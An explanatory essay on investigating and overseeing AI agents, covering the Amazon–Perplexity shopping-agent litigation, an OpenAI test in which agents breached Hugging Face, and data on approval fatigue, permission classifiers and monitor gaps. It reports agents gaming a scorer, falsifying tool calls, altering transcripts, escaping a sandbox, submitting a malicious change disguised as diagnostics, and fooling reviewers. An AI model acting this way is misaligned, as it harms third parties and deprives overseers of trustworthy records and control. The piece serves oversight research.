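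Perplexity says it is defending people's right to choose whatever AI they want. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which an agent doesn't look at.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user gives Perplexity a key, and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, Stockopedia reports. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, instead treated the assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this means a person. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and lifted the injunction.

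This ruling leaves open whether a customer's permission overrides the site's refusal. The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal counted. It limited the holding to the facts before it and noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as better law than the one it replaced. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones who accessed the site.

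The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned mainly to contract law. On the evening of 20 September it began to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents break the conditions customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint, in which it also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

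In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, the district judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The surviving claims could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges, but no court has yet decided the case as a whole.

A user's permission may be enough to keep the maker of a tool like Comet from violating the CFAA, at least in the western states and with this design, but it isn't necessarily enough for anything else. Much depends on what Amazon gave the customer. If it gave each customer a right to shop personally, the customer has no right of access to pass on to an agent. If it gave a right to use the account with whatever software the customer likes, the assistant resembles a screen reader or a password manager. Amazon's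 conditions support the first view, but how far the law should enforce such conditions is still in dispute.

A firm whose agent shops on outside sites therefore needs to record more than the employee's instruction and the successful order. A reviewer would also need to know whether the agent identified itself, whether the site allowed or refused it access, and which version of the site's terms applied that day.

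## Whether missing context can be recovered afterwards

A firm could record none of this context in advance and instead keep every agent's full transcript. If somebody later complained about a purchase or a post, an investigator could read the transcript and ask questions. Most actions never lead to a dispute, so the firm would reconstruct the context only when it needed it.

This would work fairly well for the sales manager's morning. The transcript contains both requests, so an investigator could probably see which one the agent was working on when it opened the pay table. Mishra and Sharad's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only logs and traces. But the transcript may not show where the model got the staff cost behind "14.0", and by April the manager may not remember who was in the channel in January. A much larger case from July 2026 shows how far such an inquiry can get.

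### Six days at OpenAI

That month, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it.

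In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

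They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They didn't have all of this at the start.

| Visit | Transcripts | Test of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | None yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Found the author of 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
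| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of agent activity, and then supplied a far more complete set. Someone could have read all 285 transcripts without learning that most of the activity was missing from them.

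Most of the transcripts in the final set still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The agreed scope excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Putting events in order

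The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. In this respect they were worse than the manager's five log lines. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

So Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by counting entries. If the agent saw time tₐ at entry a and time t_b at entry b, then an entry k between them got the time

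t_k ≈ tₐ + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t_b − tₐ)

If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 11:00 at entry 200, this method would place entry 150 at about 10:30. The estimate would be badly wrong if the agent had spent the first fifty minutes waiting for one command to finish. The investigators tested the method, partly against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls, and found it accurate in most cases. But when many agents were working on the same thing, even small errors sometimes left the investigators unsure which agent had made a discovery first.

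Matching records by their content worked better. The agents usually put their names in their messages, and an investigator could search the transcripts for the exact text. Account names would have been less help because many agents shared a single login to the server until early July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The content of the records also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had stolen them, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. The matching credentials are stronger evidence of a link than matching times would be, because unrelated events often happen in the same minute but are unlikely to involve the same stolen credentials.

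### What the agents wrote about their reasons

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same motive. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

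The evidence for this comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had a model label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
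| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, so the two reports differ mainly on which one mattered more. The model labelled the scorer as the primary reason for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and consider the two reasons hard to separate, so the finding that both were common is much more reliable than the ranking.

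The agents' written reasoning was unusually informative in this case because they made little effort to disguise it. They openly planned to mislead the scorer in transcripts they expected it to read. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. A model penalised in training for certain thoughts might write less candid reasoning, and a reviewer would have trouble telling.

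The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators could compare such remarks with the original instructions, which limited agents to one specified weakness in the target software.

But an agent's reasoning is evidence only of what the agent believed, which can be wrong. The agents worked hard to fool a strict scorer that they thought read everything, but no such scorer existed. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer. A reader who had only the transcripts would have believed the scorer was real.

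An agent's reasoning can sometimes also settle where its idea came from. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and about five hours later a second agent did the same. The investigators think the second agent had the idea independently, because it had written that the board was getting too crowded and that it might introduce a new convention. From the board alone, its mailbox would look like a copy of the first. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, which is good evidence of copying.

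For the manager's report, a note such as "use the budget sheet for staff costs" would be similarly useful. The agent's reasoning would help the investigator only if it mentioned the source of the staff cost, but an agent has little reason to explain a routine division.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

All of this assumes that the transcript is genuine. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In these calls, the recorded command or result didn't match what the computer had done. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. The agents said in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case in which an agent meant to deceive people.

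The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search behind the figure missed several cases the investigators knew about. Careful falsification would also be harder to detect than a test. Many agents tried to edit or delete earlier parts of their transcripts as well. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded but can't rule it out.

In its own report on the same behaviour, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use other records, or if OpenAI doesn't count small tests as affecting a log. Neither report resolves the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking it was outside their scope.

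This weakens the case for relying on transcripts alone. An auditor would need a second record that the agent can't access, as with the email that an agent left out of its own log. The manager's five log lines would serve as that record, though they contain little context.

### Asking the agent

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't question the model.

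Asking a model about a past run might not reveal much, because a model normally keeps no memory of its runs. If an investigator gives it the old transcript and asks why it acted as it did, its answer is a new interpretation of the transcript, which could be perceptive or merely plausible. The answer is useful mainly when it points to something the investigator can check.

An agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable even during the run. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had lost part of its memory when its working environment was reset. It later found the messages and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. If asked then, it would probably have denied writing them. Another agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his data was gone when he could still recover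 it.

Experiments would be more informative than questions. An investigator could restart the agent from a saved state just before it joined the attack, remove one message from the board, and see whether it still joined. Repeating this many times would give evidence about what caused the behaviour. But this is possible only if somebody has preserved the model, the saved state and a working copy of the environment.

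### Asking people

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who supplied facts missing from the transcripts. Several said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers on the board as instructions. The investigators didn't test this explanation, which was outside their scope.

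The investigators had to take some other answers on trust. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July. On 6 July, the company replaced the server that held an earlier message board with a fresh copy, which it said erased the messages. OpenAI's technical report adds that staff had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still exist, but the investigators saw no board activity from that period.

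In the manager's case, the agreement with the distributor was unwritten, so an investigator could learn about it only by asking people. It would help to question the distributor's staff separately, since the manager has an interest in remembering a generous agreement. The predecessor who made the phone call would be a better witness, if the firm can find them and they remember what they said six years ago.

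### Using a model to read the record

Many of the July transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Three people couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but acknowledge that they often had to defer to the agents' conclusions.

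The analysis agents made many errors. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators didn't notice the model deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out.

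One mistake was about context. An analysis agent summarised the change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent that submitted the change had approval from the message board. But the other agents on the board had no authority to approve changes to Hugging Face's code. The second analysis agent had inferred that authority from the transcript and adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was supposed to be judging.

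A firm could have the same problem if it asked a model whether the 09:16 post was normal. The model could infer from the earlier drafts in the channel that posting them there was a habit, but not whether the distributor still had the right to see them after a change of owner. It might also treat the agent's confidence as an answer.

The investigators think a human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the time required would have made the inquiry impossible, and they say the analysis agents let them understand the incident far faster. The model use cost $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. A firm investigating one disputed post would spend much less in total and could have a person read the whole transcript.

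### Finding the step that went wrong

In a separate line of research, models do a narrower job called failure attribution. They read the record of a task that several agents attempted and failed, and try to name the agent and the step responsible.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a common definition. Let τ be a failed run, and let Z be 1 for failure and 0 for success. Correct the action at step i, let the rest of the run unfold from there, and call the result τ̃ᵢ. Step i is a decisive error if the corrected run succeeds. Several steps may pass this test, so by convention the target is the earliest:

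i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

The step where the failure becomes visible may come well after i*.

The best-known test data is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

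*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better accuracy on the Who&When steps than methods that have a language model reason over the log, and it takes 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. This helps engineers who have thousands of failures to sort. But the 2025 methods missed the step about six times in seven, so a newer method could be much more accurate and still be wrong more than half the time. *DCFA* (2026) argues that existing methods often give shallow explanations and do worse on long records, so they may struggle with transcripts as long as those from July.

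Most such methods also don't perform the test in the definition, because they never rerun anything. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a model reads the log and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed. The estimate can be good, but it is still a guess, because the log records only what happened without the correction.

The choice of definition can change which agent gets the blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) treats failure as inevitable once every feasible continuation fails. Suppose the manager's agent did leak pay data, by writing the revealing figure into the report at 09:15 and posting it at 09:16. Either using the budget figure at 09:15 or sending the report only to the manager at 09:16 would have prevented the leak. Under the earliest-error rule, the error is writing the figure into the report. But the leak became inevitable only when the agent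 posted the report, because it could have removed the figure before then. If one agent had written the report and another had posted it, the blame would fall on a different agent under each definition.

Neither definition is enough to determine which act was improper. If the manager wanted the pay-based figure for private use, the write was fine and the post was the mistake. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault and adds a "why" to each, but the "why" is a label from a set of failure types, not the agent's reason or the rule it broke. All these methods also start with a run that somebody has already judged a failure, whereas the reviewer of the 09:16 post does not yet know whether anything went wrong.

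### What somebody had to record at the time

Persistent investigators with a transcript can recover much of each kind of missing context, but some of each kind depends on an earlier record.

| Context | What the July inquiry recovered | What needs a record made at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | The author of nearly every sampled message, and many assignments between agents | Actions lost when an agent's environment reset |
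| Meaning | That agents often saw the break-in as outside their task | Understandings known only to people who may forget or leave |
| Data lineage | How some ideas passed from one agent to another | Influences that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention |
| Security context | The limits stated in the agents' instructions | Permissions, policies and channel memberships that later changes overwrite |

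A firm that keeps complete transcripts has less need for a separate task identifier, at least when it has few disputes and the transcripts are short enough to read. It still needs exact times, old versions of its permissions, and a record of its agents' actions that the agents can't alter. These are fairly simple to save as events happen. In July, the investigators had to estimate the times, and they could not always establish what had actually run when tool calls were falsified.

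The agents on the message board had the same problem. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of that day, 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board were signed. The investigators could confirm who wrote an unsigned message only by finding the matching action in a transcript.

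## Oversight: judging an action while context is missing

Someone who checks an agent's actions as they happen may have a few seconds and far less evidence than the investigators at OpenAI, who had six days and more than a thousand transcripts. If the manager's agent had asked for permission to post report.docx at 09:16, the approver would have had to answer without knowing where the staff cost came from or who was in the channel.

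The overseer may be a person who answers such requests or a monitor, a program that checks actions automatically. Either can make two kinds of error. A false alarm stops or questions a proper action, and a miss lets an improper one through.

### One log line, two kinds of error

An approver who sees only the log line has to judge how likely such a post is to be improper and how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the action is improper, C the cost of stopping it if it is proper, and L the loss from allowing it if it is improper. On average, stopping costs less than allowing when

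p > C / (C + L)

If a leak would harm the firm 99 times as much as a needless delay, the approver should stop any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a leak. Few people calculate this threshold, but engineers choose one whenever they make a monitor more or less cautious.

But the harmless post and the leak produce the same log line, so no threshold can separate them, and the approver must either stop both or allow both.

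In an invented example, a firm's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) are improper. In 400 cases an agent opens sensitive data and then posts a file. Forty of these posts are improper, and the other ten improper actions look like routine work. Knowing what the files contain and who is in the channels would clear 320 of the 360 proper posts and expose six of the ten improper actions that look routine.

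| What the monitor does | Alerts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the log and allows everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Sees only the log and stops all 400 posts | 400 | 360 | 10 |
| Also sees the file's contents and the channel's members | 86 | 40 | 4 |

With only the log, 90 per cent of the alerts are false. The extra facts reduce that to 47 per cent and also reduce the misses. Changing the threshold could not do both. If improper actions were ten times rarer and the log-only monitor kept the same error rates, it would raise about 366 alerts, four of them correct.

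In a controlled benchmark of web applications, the method in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) caught every unauthorised request but also flagged 33.65 per cent of the authorised ones. The paper links these errors to insufficient evidence about authorisation. Its reported scores imply that about three in five alerts were false.

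*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails, the programs that decide whether to let an operation proceed, account for authorisation context. Each of its 40 scenarios presents one operation under four authorisation contexts, so a guardrail can't do well by looking at the operation alone.

### People who approve one action after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

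By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a user may also reject a safe plan to get a better one.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent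 after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to protect, and people may be more careful at work. The company also sells the product that did better, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison. The experiment measures attention more than missing context, because the command's text was enough to show the danger. Someone approving the 09:16 post could pay close attention and still lack the facts needed to decide.

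Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn oversight off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that at OpenAI, a sizable minority of users of its coding agent Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

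Some users who stop approving each step still watch the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, though it notes that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks.

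In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude sorted the reasons itself, and this category includes both cases where the agent lacked facts and cases where it made a mistake.

The data record how often people approved or interrupted an action, but not whether they understood it or made the right decision. The study's other sample is 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one using only the context sent with it. It estimated that 73 per cent of the calls had some human involvement, and calls this an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified a human where there was none. But customers may also have staff who review the agent's work later, which the sample can't show, so the figure isn't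 a firm upper bound on all human review.

### Automatic permission checks

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. File reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. A language model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow the remaining, riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls in two stages. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and the slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

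Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

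Both stages get the same evidence and differ only in the final instruction. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It represents about nine actions out of 52, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out improper actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for the classifier to detect too.

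We can't work out from these rates what share of the classifier's alerts are false, because that also depends on how often the agent does something improper, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one call in 1,000 were improper (an invented rate), 10,000 calls would include ten improper ones. The classifier would stop about eight of these along with 40 proper ones, so about five in six alerts would be false. This may be tolerable, since after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. It receives the classifier's reason for refusing and looks for a safer way, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

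In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user did not ask for. A task identifier would connect the overwrite to the right request but would not show whether the request covered it.

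In Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside the sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where Codex can act freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. They don't give the sample's size. The figure suggests few false alarms, but only if the users were right to approve, and the same article lists fatigue among the reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues don't treat it as a guarantee of security,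 because it never sees what happens inside the sandbox and testers found ways to mislead it.

### How much to show the overseer

Several results support giving an overseer more context. In code review, a change can look correct on its own and still break something elsewhere. OpenAI's automated code reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole code base and not only the changed lines, according to a summary of a talk by Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

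Anthropic got a similar result after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public and whether a command might destroy unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. The changes included new rules as well as new facts, so the improvement can't all be credited to context. The article doesn't give false-alarm rates from before and after the changes, so the new version may have missed fewer attacks simply because it blocked more actions.

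A reviewer needs to know whether a repository is public for the same reason they need to know who was in the sales channel. Code that is routine to send to the team's private repository may be a leak if it goes to a public one.

An overseer may also need the earlier part of the run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. A user had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions of the public project it was working on asked for contributions through GitHub. The model got around its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Someone who had read only the project's instructions might have thought the post was what they asked for.

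OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the run and ask the user to review it. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more improper actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI published no error rates. The safeguards may also do less well on new kinds of failure, because OpenAI built them in response to failures like those in the replay.

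But more text can make a judgement worse. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the set of actions that went beyond the user's request when its input also included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. For instance, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept the claim. When the classifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest improper actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

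Other evidence favours showing the agent's reasoning to monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study in which access to the reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent. The two results may not conflict, because the tests could involve different kinds of failure. An agent that is hiding something may reveal it in its reasoning. But when an agent goes too far while trying to help, it usually has a sincere justification, and reading it makes the action seem more reasonable.

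The source of the context probably matters more than the amount. The user's own words seem to help, as do facts from systems the agent doesn't control, such as a list of channel members. The agent's own account is poor evidence that anyone gave permission, as with the supposed approval for the change to Hugging Face's code.

Anthropic's classifier doesn't see query results, so it can't determine whether the agent found the identifier "job abc123" in one or made it up. Anthropic accepts this gap in data lineage because planted instructions also arrive in those results. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

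The evidence on fatigue in people concerns the number of requests more than the length of each one. It supports asking less often, but it doesn't justify leaving out facts needed to decide. "Post report.docx to sales-team?" gives the manager little to think about. "Post a report that may contain pay data to 14 people, two of them from another company?" is longer but much harder to approve without thinking. (The 14 is invented.) The software could write the second version only if it knew who was in the channel and that the agent had opened the pay table.

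Context can also help after an alert. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews alerts about Codex from the company's security software. This agent reads the user's original request, the approvals and the tool results, then helps the security team separate expected behaviour from harmless mistakes and real problems. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the agent is right.

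### Letting a monitor answer "unknown"

Most of these checks end in a yes or a no even when the evidence can't support either. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes a monitor that can also report that it doesn't know. It compares events with a list of expectations, such as "HR approves any report containing pay data before the agent posts it". It asks separately whether it has found a matching event and whether it was in a position to see one. Applied to that rule, the results look like this:

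| What the monitor finds | Were the approval records working and complete? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An approval for this report | Yes | Observed |
| No approval | Yes | Unobserved |
| No approval | No, or unclear | Unknown |
| An approval that may be for a different report | Either | Unknown |
| HR's recorded refusal | Yes | Violated |

The two "no approval" rows would look the same in an ordinary alert, but only the "unobserved" result is evidence that something is wrong. Even then, HR may have approved the post by phone, so Brömme doesn't let the monitor treat the result as proof that no approval took place.

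The monitor can still raise false alarms if its list of expectations is incomplete. If the list forbids showing draft figures to outsiders and nobody has added the distributor's exception, the monitor will report a breach every quarter even though the firm allows the disclosure. Unclear delegation is another cause. If the list allows reads of the pay table only for the pay review, a monitor without a task identifier could not determine whether the 09:07 read was a breach. Under Brömme's scheme, it should return "unknown".

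The monitor can also miss a harmful act that nobody foresaw, because it has no expectation to compare the act with. The scheme counts an expectation only after the event that triggers it. For example, the HR rule applies only if the report contains pay data, so if the monitor can't trace "14.0" to the pay table, it may never check for an approval.

When the monitor returns "unknown", somebody still has to decide whether the post goes ahead. Brömme separates the strength of the evidence from the harm the action could do, and the cost rule above suggests how to combine them. A firm could hold an uncertain action that it can't undo, but allow a reversible one and keep the record for later review. If the firm stopped every unknown action, its staff would soon face the long series of requests that wore down the testers. If it allowed them all, it would have the least protection against actions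 with the poorest records. Brömme's draft is conceptual and reports no tests, so we don't know how often such a monitor would return "unknown" in ordinary work.

### Actions that no monitor sees

A monitor's error rates apply only to the actions it checks. Charnock and colleagues collect evidence of gaps in coverage at AI companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. The monitoring didn't cover activity outside Claude Code and missed all calls by sub-agents.

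According to the same paper, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic lacked monitoring. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The share of traffic monitored is a poor measure of protection because improper actions may be concentrated in the unmonitored traffic. If, hypothetically, half of them were there, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of the improper actions in monitored traffic would catch only 45 per cent overall. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

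A monitor can misjudge a sub-agent even when it checks the sub-agent's actions. If the office agent tells the payroll agent to fetch everyone's pay, that instruction appears in the payroll agent's record where the user's message would normally be. To a monitor reading only that record, the payroll agent would appear to be doing exactly what its user asked. Anthropic's auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, because the monitor can still compare it with what the human wanted at that point.

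Alerts also have to reach someone in time. Charnock and colleagues note that many monitors check actions only after they happen, and that later filters may discard an alert before anyone reads it. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated how well software summarises the alerts from its internal monitoring or how well people review them. If the sales manager's firm had a monitor that flagged the 09:16 post at 09:30, the channel's members would already have had fourteen minutes to read the report.

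## Accountability: who can be made to answer, and with what evidence

If report.docx revealed a salesperson's pay, an alert at 09:30 came too late to keep the figure from the team. The salesperson will want to know who is responsible and what they will do about it.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. In the manager's case it could be the head of HR, who might ask why staff costs appeared in a sales report, decide that this broke the firm's rules and withdraw the manager's access to the pay table.

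A log can help explain what an agent did, but people still have to ask the questions, judge the answers and order a remedy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) therefore treats a log as possible evidence in that procedure, not the procedure itself. A firm could keep excellent logs and still not be accountable if the people its agents affected had nobody to complain to.

A forum can also reach a decision on poor evidence, depending on who has to prove what. Under a rule that managers answer for everything an agent does with their account, HR would need only the five log lines. But that rule would also punish a manager whose agent had obeyed an instruction an outsider planted in a spreadsheet. If HR instead had to prove the manager did something wrong, missing context would protect careless managers as well as innocent ones.

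An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it can't lose a job or pay a refund, so the actor who answers to the forum has to be a person or an organisation. When several organisations' agents have worked on one task, somebody has to find out which organisation should answer.

### A cheap flight that became a business-class ticket

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives an example. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and wants a refund, but can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

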